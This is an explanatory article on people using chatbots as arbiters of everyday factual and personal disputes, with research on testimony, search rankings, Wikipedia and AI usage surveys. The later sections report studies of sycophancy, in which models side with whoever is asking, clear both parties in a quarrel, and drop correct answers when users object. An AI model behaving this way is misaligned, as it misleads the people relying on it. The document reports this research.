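# Chatbots as arbiters of everyday factual disputes

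## What it means to settle a dispute by asking a chatbot

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have increasingly used chatbots, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language, to settle disagreements about facts. Suppose Ana says at dinner that Rome is further north than New York, and Ben says the opposite. They ask a chatbot on a phone, it answers that Rome is further north, and they move on. Ana is right. Rome is at about 41.9 degrees north and New York at about 40.7, which puts Rome about 130 kilometres further north. Ben's mistake is easy to make because New York has much colder winters.

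This is an everyday factual dispute, a disagreement between ordinary people about a question that has a true answer. An outside source can play several roles in it. Ben's cousin, who remembers reading both latitudes off a chart, would be a witness, and Ana and Ben would still have to weigh her report alongside everything else they know. A geography teacher might act as an adviser and tell Ben that winter temperature is a poor guide to latitude, because western Europe gets mild air off the Atlantic. Ben can accept or dispute the point, and he still decides for himself. But when the phone at the dinner table gives an answer, Ana and Ben both accept it and stop looking, which makes the phone an arbiter, a third party whose answer the people in a dispute treat as settling it.

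The chatbot is an arbiter only if Ana and Ben treat it as one. If Ben had said that chatbots make things up and gone to fetch an atlas, the same answer would have been one more report to weigh. A source can therefore be an arbiter without being reliable. Two people can reasonably let a coin decide who washes up, but if they let it decide which city is further north, they can settle the question and both be mistaken.

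Before they ask, exactly one of the two is right. If the arbiter gives the right answer with probability *p*, then afterwards both are right with probability *p* and both are wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The expected number of true beliefs goes from 1 to 2*p*, which is a gain whenever *p* is above one half. By that measure, even a mediocre arbiter helps. But a wrong answer leaves them worse off than before, because Ana has given up a true belief for a false one and they no longer have a disagreement that might have led someone to check an atlas.

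This arithmetic doesn't apply to a quarrel over whether Ben was rude to contradict Ana in front of their guests, because people who know all the facts can still disagree about conduct. Real quarrels often mix questions of fact, such as who promised to book the table, with questions of judgment, such as how much the lapse matters. A chatbot will answer both in the same even tone. Users ask both kinds of question. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that 18 percent of people across six countries had used AI in the past week to answer factual questions and 20 percent had used it for advice.

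### Testimony, authority and deference

Ben has never measured a latitude, and nearly all his beliefs about where cities are come from people or books. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for coming to believe something because someone says it is so. For example, if a stranger at the station says that the Milan train leaves from platform 4, you believe them and go there.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles you to believe a stranger. David Hume, writing in 1748, thought that you need grounds of your own, which come from experience of how often people's reports turn out to be true. Thomas Reid, in 1764, thought that people may trust a speaker by default unless something counts against it, such as a sign that the speaker is joking or drunk. Hume's side can argue that trusting without grounds looks gullible, because speakers lie and make mistakes. Reid's side has a good reply, which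 is that children must believe a great deal of what adults tell them before they can check anyone's record. Adults are in a similar position, since most of what they know about who is reliable also came from other people.

A chatbot challenges the second position in particular, because accounts of testimony tend to rely on features that only persons have. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identified three of them. A testifier must intend to convey what she tells, be answerable for it as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone a hearer can trust in the full sense. Her failure can therefore count as a betrayal, while a machine's failure is only a breakdown. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg observed that when a computer gives a false result, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program.

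The exclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds. Jennifer Lackey's influential definition of testimony covers any act of communication that a hearer may reasonably take as conveying the information, and the phone's answer about Rome seems to fit. Lackey nonetheless reserves testimony for persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements fake testimony, but allows that a traveller who discovers that the voice is automated may keep her reason for believing it. In Freiman's example, a car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, and the driver simply believes it.

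Freiman's remedy is a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state something that can be true or false, no other human may be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and it must seem to the hearer like something a human would produce. The answer about Rome meets all three, as would the opposite answer, so the category doesn't settle whether Ben should believe it. A follower of Hume would want a track record from the phone, just as from the cousin. A follower of Reid who bases default trust on the speaker's honesty and responsibility can't extend it to the phone, which has neither, and would naturally fall back on a track record or on trust in the company behind the product.

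An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than you to get the truth in some domain, and that you rightly recognise as such. A pharmacist is an authority on whether two medicines are safe together, but not on whether your roof needs replacing. Deference means adopting a source's answer because it is that source's answer, without judging the evidence yourself. You defer to the pharmacist if you decide not to buy a second medicine because she says it isn't safe with the first. If she takes you through the data on how the two drugs interact and you understand it, you have learned from an authority without deferring to her.

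A person can also defer to someone who is not an authority, as when a boy takes his older brother's word on everything. Philosophers disagree about how an authority's verdict should affect the reasons you already had. On the preemption view, the verdict replaces those reasons, while on the total evidence view, you weigh it along with them. Ana and Ben certainly defer to the chatbot, but whether it is an authority depends on how often it gets such questions right, which they cannot tell from its answer.

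### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It aims to minimise the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over all the text.

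A language model learns facts along with grammar, because a model that has learned Rome's latitude is better at continuing a sentence about it. It learns popular errors the same way. Training measures how well the model's predictions fit the text, so if many writers assume that Rome is far to the south of New York, the model learns to predict that assumption too.

A model at this stage continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore tune it on human judgments. People write sample answers, then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, commonly assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). They then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores. Raters can check some claims but will miss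 others, and they tend to like answers that are clear and polite and that support their views. This preference is one cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person asking. Developers also train current models on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and many models work through intermediate steps before they reply.

Many questions involve a further stage called retrieval, in which software searches the web when the question is asked and gives the model the text of the pages it finds. The model then composes its answer from that text. If the text includes both latitudes, the model can answer the Rome question by comparing two numbers. But a page can be wrong, or it can be about the wrong place. Rome in the US state of Georgia is at about 34 degrees north, and a chatbot that used that figure would wrongly say that Ben was right and cite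 a source for it.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of each token. Two people who ask the same question on their own phones can therefore get the same answer in different words, and sometimes different answers.

A chatbot learns to write fluently in the first stage of training, and its wording is fluent whether or not the content is true. In people, fluency is a useful clue, because someone who half remembers a fact tends to hesitate. Suppose a friend speaks smoothly 90 percent of the time when she is right and 45 percent of the time when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, hearing her speak smoothly multiplies the odds that she is right by 90/45, which doubles them. A chatbot writes smoothly nearly always, right or wrong, so the ratio is about 1 and its fluency barely changes the odds. An explicit statement of doubt can be informative,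 though, if the model produces such statements more often when it is wrong.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, has the best breakdown by age for the United States. Forty-nine percent said they ever use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. The percentages below are shares of all adults in each age group, including those who never use chatbots.

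| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one to search for information | Read AI summaries in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 54% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 53% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 38% |

Young people are far more likely to look things up with chatbots, but almost all of the gap exists because more of them use chatbots at all. Older people who use chatbots are at least as likely as young users to look things up with them. Dividing the second column by the first gives 82 percent for the youngest group and 87 or 88 percent for the others. The last column also matters for Ana and Ben, because they may get a machine-written verdict from an ordinary search engine without having decided to consult a chatbot.

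Worldwide user counts come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as a whole in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet, Google's parent, announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures cover different periods and many of the same people, so adding them would be a mistake.

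Chatbot use has grown quickly. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has surveyed the same six countries every year since 2024. Weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and Simon put it at 51 percent for 2026. The share of people who had used AI in the past week to get information rose from 11 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025 and 38 percent in 2026. These figures cover questions of every sort, from recipes to tax. Neither "getting information" nor "answering factual questions" distinguishes one curious person from two people settling a bet, so the number of disputes that end this way is unknown.

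The 2026 survey helps explain why people settle disputes by asking a chatbot. Among people who used AI for factual questions, 75 percent trusted the answers. Yet when Simon and colleagues asked for the main reasons for using AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said the information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. Like Ana and Ben, people seem to choose a chatbot because it is within reach, and to trust it once they use it.

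News is a harder test for chatbots than latitudes, because the facts are recent and often contested. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. A third of these users, or about 3 percent of everyone surveyed, had asked a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was. The practice ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People in such places are using chatbots to judge the outlets they might otherwise have used to check the chatbots. Among people who use chatbots, 44 percent trusted them for news, compared with 17 percent of those who do not.

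In the same survey, 4 percent of respondents across 27 markets said that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19 percent for search engines. Only 9 percent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4 percent amounts to roughly two in five of those users. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate good habits. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that among chatbot users who do click through, 44 percent want to verify the facts and 43 percent want to check the source. Users who don't regularly click through, probably a majority, mostly stop at the chatbot's answer.

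## Reference books, Google and Wikipedia as earlier arbiters

Before the web, two people who disagreed about a fact needed a book that both would accept, and the Guinness brewery published one to settle such disputes. In *Why was the Guinness World Records book first published?*, Pilastro gives the company's version. In November 1951 Sir Hugh Beaver, the brewery's managing director, was out shooting in County Wexford when his party missed some golden plovers. The party argued about whether the plover was the fastest game bird in Europe, and couldn't find the answer in any reference book. Beaver supposed that people in the 81,400 pubs of Britain and Ireland had similar arguments every night. In 1954 Guinness commissioned the twins Norris and Ross McWhirter, who ran a fact-finding agency in London, to compile *The Guinness Book of Records*.

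Some details are uncertain. Pilastro dates the McWhirters' first meeting with Guinness to 12 September 1954, but then quotes Norris McWhirter remembering it as Tuesday the 14th. Pilastro also gives the publication date as 3 October 1955, while Smithsonian Magazine gives 27 August and describes Beaver wondering aloud about the bird rather than arguing about it. But the accounts agree that Guinness supplied the book to pubs as a promotion. The copies had waterproof covers.

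The editors of such a book settle on an answer before the argument starts, so the answer can't depend on who is asking or how they phrase the question, and both drinkers can read the same line. But a misprint stays in every copy until the next edition, and the book is no help with a question its editors didn't foresee.

### Following Google's ranking

A search engine covers far more questions than any book, but it returns a list of pages and, in principle, leaves the user to judge which one to choose. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust* (2007), tested how much judging people do. They gave college students search tasks and used an eye tracker to record where the students looked on the screen.

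The later study *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* describes the experiment's design, in which three groups of students each worked through ten tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order. The experimenters swapped the first two results for the second group and reversed the order of the whole page for the third, so that Google's top result appeared last. If students chose by reading the short extracts under each link, they should have still clicked the good results when these were moved down the page.

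Pan and colleagues found that students still strongly favoured links near the top when choosing what to click, even when the extracts beneath those links were less relevant. Students who got the rearranged pages examined them more closely but were less successful at their tasks. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found much the same when they varied the position of the right result. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

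Laziness could explain part of this, since someone who reads from the top and stops at the first passable link will also favour high positions. But eye tracking showed that students sometimes clicked a higher link after looking at a more relevant one below it, which suggests that they trusted the ranking. The sample was small, and students in 2007 may not resemble searchers now. The title of the later study reports a decline in trust.

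The students also had some reason to trust the ranking. Fallis (2008) notes in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* that Google tends to place more accurate websites above less accurate ones, so a high position is some evidence of quality. The experimenters had broken that link, and the students were only partly able to notice.

### Wikipedia, Britannica and the case for trust

For many questions, people who followed the search ranking ended up reading Wikipedia, the encyclopaedia that anyone can edit. Its articles came first or second in most internet searches, according to MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008), so their quality matters.

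*Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005) describes the best-known test, in which the news staff of the journal *Nature* asked independent scholars to review pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The staff sent out 50 pairs and got 42 usable reviews. Reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article, according to *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) in Wikipedia's newspaper, the Signpost. Only eight of the errors were serious, four in each encyclopaedia.

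Britannica demanded a retraction. It complained that *Nature* had sent some reviewers only extracts, or text pieced together from several entries, so they marked material as missing that Britannica covered elsewhere. It also objected to how *Nature* had presented the result. Wikipedia had about a third more errors, but *Nature* had concluded that the difference "was not particularly great" (quoted in Gallagher, *Heavyweight bout*). Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and said the comparison was fair.

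Fallis is too generous in siding with *Nature* on the ground that nothing suggests any flaws in its method favoured Wikipedia. If reviewers did mark Britannica down for material that *Nature* had cut, Britannica's error count is too high and the real gap is wider than a third. The totals also depend on who did the counting. A blog post, *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, calculates a correlation of 0.574 between the two encyclopaedias' errors on the same topic, perhaps because some topics are hard to write about or some reviewers were picky. A picky reviewer raises both counts, so the comparison between the encyclopaedias is more trustworthy than the figure of three or four errors per article.

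Fallis, a philosopher who works on information, used this evidence to argue that people are likely to gain knowledge from Wikipedia even if it is less accurate than Britannica. He compared Wikipedia with what people would read if it didn't exist, which in most cases would be whatever free website their search engine turned up. Studies had found plenty of errors on such sites, and fewer people check them. When researchers planted plausible errors in Wikipedia, volunteers typically removed them within minutes. But a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been involved in the Kennedy assassinations stayed up for more than four months.

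People also want more from a source than accuracy. Following the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Fallis considers how much a person can learn from it, how quickly, and how many people can do so. These values can conflict, and the right balance depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which city is further north can accept a slightly higher risk of error to get a free answer in ten seconds. That risk is too high for someone choosing a medical treatment, whom Fallis advises to check any encyclopaedia against an independent source.

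The main objection came from another philosopher, P. D. Magnus, who questioned whether readers can tell good entries from bad ones. On an ordinary website, bad spelling or an absurd claim warns the reader to be careful with the rest. Wikipedia's volunteers quickly remove both, leaving subtler mistakes in an article that now looks respectable. Fallis replies that spelling mistakes do not correlate with inaccuracy, so readers lose little when they disappear. Removing absurd claims protects readers who would have believed them, and this benefit has to be weighed against the loss to readers who would have taken them as a warning.

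The reply works well for spelling but less well for absurd claims, which tell an alert reader something about the author. Editing them out doesn't make the author's other statements any truer. Fallis's better answer is that Wikipedia supplies other clues in their place. Volunteers put warnings at the top of disputed articles. Every article has an edit history that records all its earlier versions and a talk page where contributors argue about changes. Fallis admits that few readers open either, but a reader who doubts a sentence can use them to find out when it appeared and whether anyone objected.

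### When an error becomes its own evidence

Checking Wikipedia against a second source works only if that source is independent. In 2008 a student from New York edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up as a joke. Newspapers picked up the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited one of them as evidence for it. Eric Randall told the story in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (*The New Yorker*, 2014).

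In circular sourcing, a writer copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia into print, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the printed version as the source. Each of them follows a sensible rule. Wikipedia requires published sources for any claim that someone is likely to challenge, but if the copied claim is wrong, this requirement ends up protecting the error.

Readers who mistake a copy of Wikipedia for an independent source will be too confident in what they read. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that Wikipedia would state it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Reading it there moves the odds that it is true from 1:1 to 9:1, or 90 percent. An independent newspaper with the same record would multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81:1, or almost 99 percent. But a newspaper that copies Wikipedia would print the claim whether or not it was true, so the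 odds stay at 9:1. A reader who thinks this newspaper is independent overestimates the probability by nearly nine percentage points, and the error grows with every further copy.

Fallis thought the danger manageable because most copies of Wikipedia at the time were word for word and easy to recognise. He conceded in a note that a site could use Wikipedia without copying its wording or citing it, and that readers would then struggle to notice. Chatbots have made this common. A language model trained on Wikipedia rewords the material, so a chatbot's answer can look like a second opinion on a Wikipedia article when it comes from the same source.

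### Wikipedia in the High Court

Fallis also expected readers to allow for errors in Wikipedia, since most of them know it can be wrong. Judges should find this especially easy, because their training and professional norms direct them to the original decisions, and litigants are entitled to an expert ruling. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Wikipedia influences judges anyway.

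The researchers chose Ireland, where judges cite earlier decisions as precedents and where fewer than ten cases had Wikipedia articles. Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote 154 new articles, each summarising an Irish Supreme Court decision. The researchers had paired the decisions by year, area of law and how they had been cited. They published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other. The 77 decisions whose articles were held back showed what would have happened without Wikipedia.

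The researchers then counted how often later judgments cited each decision. Citations fell during the pandemic, so a simple comparison of before and after would mislead. They calculated instead

effect = (published, after − published, before) − (withheld, after − withheld, before).

A fall that is equal in both groups does not affect this calculation. An article added about 0.12 citations a month to a decision that had previously received 0.52, a rise of 23 percent. Chance could produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100, so the overall result is suggestive at best.

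The results are clearer when the courts are considered separately. In the High Court, where most of these cases begin, citations rose by 66 percent, an increase that chance alone is very unlikely to produce. Thompson and colleagues found no effect in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. They suggest that workload explains the difference, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the higher courts had one for every 26. This is plausible, but the courts differ in other ways too, and the experiment didn't vary workload.

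Thompson and colleagues also compared the wording of judgments and articles. They turned each text into a list of word frequencies, giving less weight to words that are common everywhere, and calculated the cosine of the angle between the lists for a judgment and an article. The cosine is 1 when two texts use words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Any judgment that discusses a case will somewhat resemble a summary of it, so the researchers used the unpublished articles as a baseline. Judgments were slightly closer to the published articles than this baseline, by about 0.01, and the difference remained when the researchers removed direct quotations. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard in some versions of the test, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from citations.

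It is less certain who was reading Wikipedia. The articles increased citations that supported a judge's conclusion but hardly changed the number of citations that a judge rejected as irrelevant. Thompson and colleagues take this as a sign that judges or their staff used the articles directly, since lawyers on both sides would have brought in cases of both kinds. However, their test compares absolute numbers, and supporting citations were already about seven times as common as rejected ones, so an equal percentage rise in both would also have added far more supporting citations. Most of the extra citations were neutral mentions, and the lawyers' filings, which could settle the matter, were not available.

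An earlier draft, *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022), put the overall rise at 39 percent, which is another reason not to rely on the exact figure. According to the draft, the articles reached people so easily because they came first on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in almost every search for a case by name, and the search engines used their text in summary boxes beside the results. The students wrote under supervision and with access to a law library, so the articles probably misled no one, but a judge couldn't have known from the page how they were written.

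### Checking a false story by searching

The standard advice to anyone who doubts a claim is to search for it, and Fallis recommends a second source when the stakes are high. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested the advice to search. In the one described in Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, 3,006 people judged the accuracy of recently published news stories. Those encouraged to search online were 19 percent more likely to rate a false story as true than those who didn't search. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would have believed a story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching. The other four experiments gave consistent results.

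Aslett and colleagues found the harm concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. A new false story is hard to check because the first sites to match its wording are often repeating it, and corrections take time to appear. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality outlets, but its effect on true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. So searching seems to have made obscure stories more believable, whether or not they were true.

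Searching helped in another study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. Timing may explain the difference between the studies, since a search on a claim that has circulated for months can turn up rebuttals that don't yet exist for yesterday's story. If so, Ana and Ben can safely search for Rome's latitude, but they should be careful when they search for a headline from this morning.

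### What a chatbot's answer keeps

Reference books, Google and Wikipedia could be wrong, and people deferred to them more than the evidence warranted. But users had several ways to catch a mistake, and a single chatbot answer offers only some of them.

A page of search results shows several sources at once, so even someone who clicks the first link has seen that there are others, and Pan's students did look harder when the order was wrong. A chatbot with retrieval may retrieve the same pages, but it combines them into one reply, and the user learns that they disagree only if the reply mentions it. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people researching cars to an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model. People with the language model finished faster and were about as accurate on routine questions,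 but when the model got a fact wrong, they did much worse than people using ordinary search.

Readers still get named sources when a chatbot retrieves pages and links to them, but not when it answers from training alone. The links help only readers who open them. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Google tends to show summaries for queries phrased as questions, and people may click less on those anyway, so the summaries may not cause the whole difference. Still, the 1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the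 roughly two in five chatbot news users who say they regularly click through, though news readers may be more careful than people looking up a fact.

Chatbots have no real equivalent of Wikipedia's edit history. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and a user who gets a different answer next month can't look up what changed or who changed it. The earlier conversation stays in the user's account, but it contains only what the chatbot wrote, without any explanation of why a later answer differs.

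Users can question a chatbot's answer directly, which they can't do with a printed book, and doing so is much quicker than posting on a Wikipedia talk page. But objections on a talk page come from other people, some of whom have read the sources, whereas a sycophantic model may change its answer just because the user insists. A Wikipedia reader who finds a mistake can also correct it for later readers, while a chatbot corrected by one user can still repeat the error to the next.

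## Two people in a quarrel, each with a chatbot

Ana and Ben shared one phone and got one answer. In a quarrel between partners, friends or relatives, each person can ask alone, and the chatbot then gets only that person's account. *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026) describes people who paste in a text message and ask what the sender meant, or who recount an argument step by step. Some young people then show the reply to the other person as a "receipt", meaning proof that they are right. A teenager might paste in a text from her mother, ask whether her parents are too strict, and show them the answer.

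Jimmie Manning, who studies communication at the University of Nevada, asks his students how people respond to "receipts", or proof produced in an argument. They mostly report excuses and rolled eyes. That reaction is reasonable when the proof is a chatbot's answer, because one party chose the chatbot, told the story and worded the question. Only one of the two accepts the answer, so the chatbot is not acting as an arbiter.

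Giving the chatbot both sides doesn't fully solve the problem. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said*, a reporter recorded an argument with her boyfriend and asked ChatGPT about the transcript. It suggested that she was doing too much of the emotional work in the relationship. She asked for a more balanced answer and got much the same verdict. She got a useful answer only after telling ChatGPT to avoid blame and asking what was missing on her own side. The transcript contained both people's words, but only she asked the questions. Since late 2025 ChatGPT has also offered group chats, which let several people, including both parties to a quarrel, question the model in the same conversation.

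There are no good figures on how common this is. One popular statistic is that nearly half of young Americans have asked AI for relationship advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to all American adults under 30, but it comes from an annual survey of single people by Match, whose parent company owns Tinder and Hinge. In that survey, "relationship advice" also includes help with a dating profile. The paper cites another survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, but this doesn't show how many asked AI to judge a quarrel.

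### The *Science* study of personal conflicts

A paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, has much better evidence on how chatbots respond to such requests. Myra Cheng told Fortune (2026) that the project began when she noticed people around her using AI for relationship advice and sometimes being misled because it took their side. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the 11 models tested between March and August 2025: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download.

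The researchers used 11,587 prompts, of which 3,027 were ordinary requests for advice and 6,560 were statements about doing something harmful or dishonest. The other 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51 percent of these cases, and they endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest actions. On the advice questions, people endorsed the asker's actions 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher.

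Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users 49 percent more often than humans did. The 49 is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The researchers picked the 2,000 Reddit posts because Reddit's verdict had gone against the writers, so the human rate there was zero, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The three figures of 48, 51 and 47 also average about 49.

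The endorsement rate includes only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, a median of 885 per model out of 3,027 on the advice questions. Most of the advice therefore took no explicit side, though the preprint reports that models still endorsed users much more than people did when the researchers included the other replies. The zero for Reddit is the verdict of the forum as a whole. Some readers surely disagreed with it, so the 51 percent doesn't measure how much more lenient a model is than a typical person.

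The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such replies affect the person asking. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post that readers had condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Participants then rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were after supportive replies than after critical ones.

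| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support. Neither a friendly tone nor the label affected these judgments, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from AI. Participants rated the supportive replies as better and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. They called the chatbot objective or fair about equally often in both versions.

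The experiments had no neutral group, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, the critical version condemned the user whatever the story was. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and becoming less sure of that did them no good. The experiments do show that people move towards the verdict they get, even when they lived through the event and the chatbot had only their account of it.

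### When both sides win

Nearly all these disputes are about conduct. Someone who thinks Reddit was too harsh can say the models were right to be lenient, and no fact can settle it. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing whether models would clear both people in the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit had cleared, had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view, and asked the same 11 models to judge each version separately. On average, a model told both people they were not at fault in 48 percent of the conflicts. The rates ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for a small Llama model.

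Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*). Most researchers send questions through an API, a connection meant for programmers, but Klem and Peters also used the apps that ordinary people use.

| Model | Cleared both sides, app | Cleared both sides, API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
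| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

For three of the four models, testing through the API would have made the problem look about half as large as it is for the public.

In some of these pairs, it may be fair to find neither person in the wrong. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother then asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with coworkers. The daughter's anger and the mother's night out might both be reasonable, and the second account is kinder to the mother. A person who heard only one version might well side with whoever told it too. But real accounts of a quarrel differ in the same way, so a mother and daughter who each asked a chatbot alone could both be told they were not in the wrong.

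### When the question has a true answer

These results don't show how a chatbot will handle a question of fact. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers use "sycophancy" for behaviours as different as accepting a false claim and praising the user too much. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Gemini was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on mathematical and medical questions.

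In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) give the most detailed recent figures on how a user's opinion changes a model's factual answers. They put about 42,600 questions with short, checkable answers to 14 open-weight models, asking each question alone, then with a correct opinion from the user, then with an incorrect one. Averaged over nine topics, the models abandoned 19.5 percent of the answers they had got right when asked alone if the user's opinion was incorrect, and fixed 52.8 percent of the answers they had got wrong if it was correct.

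In a dispute, this makes the verdict depend on who is typing. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of geography questions right when nobody states a view, and that whenever it is wrong about Ana and Ben's question, it gives Ben's answer. With a correct opinion in the question, the models in this study kept 96.5 percent of their correct geography answers and fixed 53.9 percent of their wrong ones. If Ana types the question and says what she thinks, the chance of a correct answer is

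0.8 × 0.965 + 0.2 × 0.539 ≈ 0.88.

With an incorrect opinion, the models kept 85.1 percent of their correct answers and fixed 11.6 percent of their wrong ones. If Ben types, the chance is

0.8 × 0.851 + 0.2 × 0.116 ≈ 0.70.

Ben's chance of winning the argument is therefore 12 percent when Ana types and 30 percent when he does. Average accuracy is 79 percent, almost the same as when neither states an opinion, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the effect.

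If they each ask on their own phone, both may win. Assume that the two opinions act independently on the answer the model would otherwise have given. Each phone then agrees with its owner with probability

0.8 × 0.965 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 0.539 × 0.884 ≈ 0.21.

So about one time in five, the same model would give Ana and Ben opposite answers, and both would return to the argument more confident.

The best commercial chatbots probably do better than this. Larger models in the study resisted incorrect opinions better, and Seo and colleagues made every model answer in a word or phrase without reasoning or searching. On the easiest geography questions, the models gave up 10.7 percent of their correct answers.

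The wording of the opinion also matters. When the user gave no opinion, the models were right 57 percent of the time. This fell to 28 percent when the user wrote "we think the answer is" and asked what "we" think, though some models may have taken that as a request to repeat the group's view. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Opinions had the least influence when the user was "not very sure" of them. Users who claimed to be experts themselves, or who asked the model not to let them down, had about as much influence as other users.

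A user can also object after getting an answer, though the figures for this come from older models. In SycEval, models changed their answers to fit the user's objections in about 58 percent of cases, according to a summary in *PARROT* (2025), but most of these changes were from wrong to right. After changing an answer, they kept to the user's position 78.5 percent of the time. In 2024 Philippe Laban and colleagues showed that just asking "Are you sure?" could make models drop correct answers. The question adds no information about the topic, so a person who repeats it until the answer changes learns nothing from the change.

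### Why chatbots agree with the person asking

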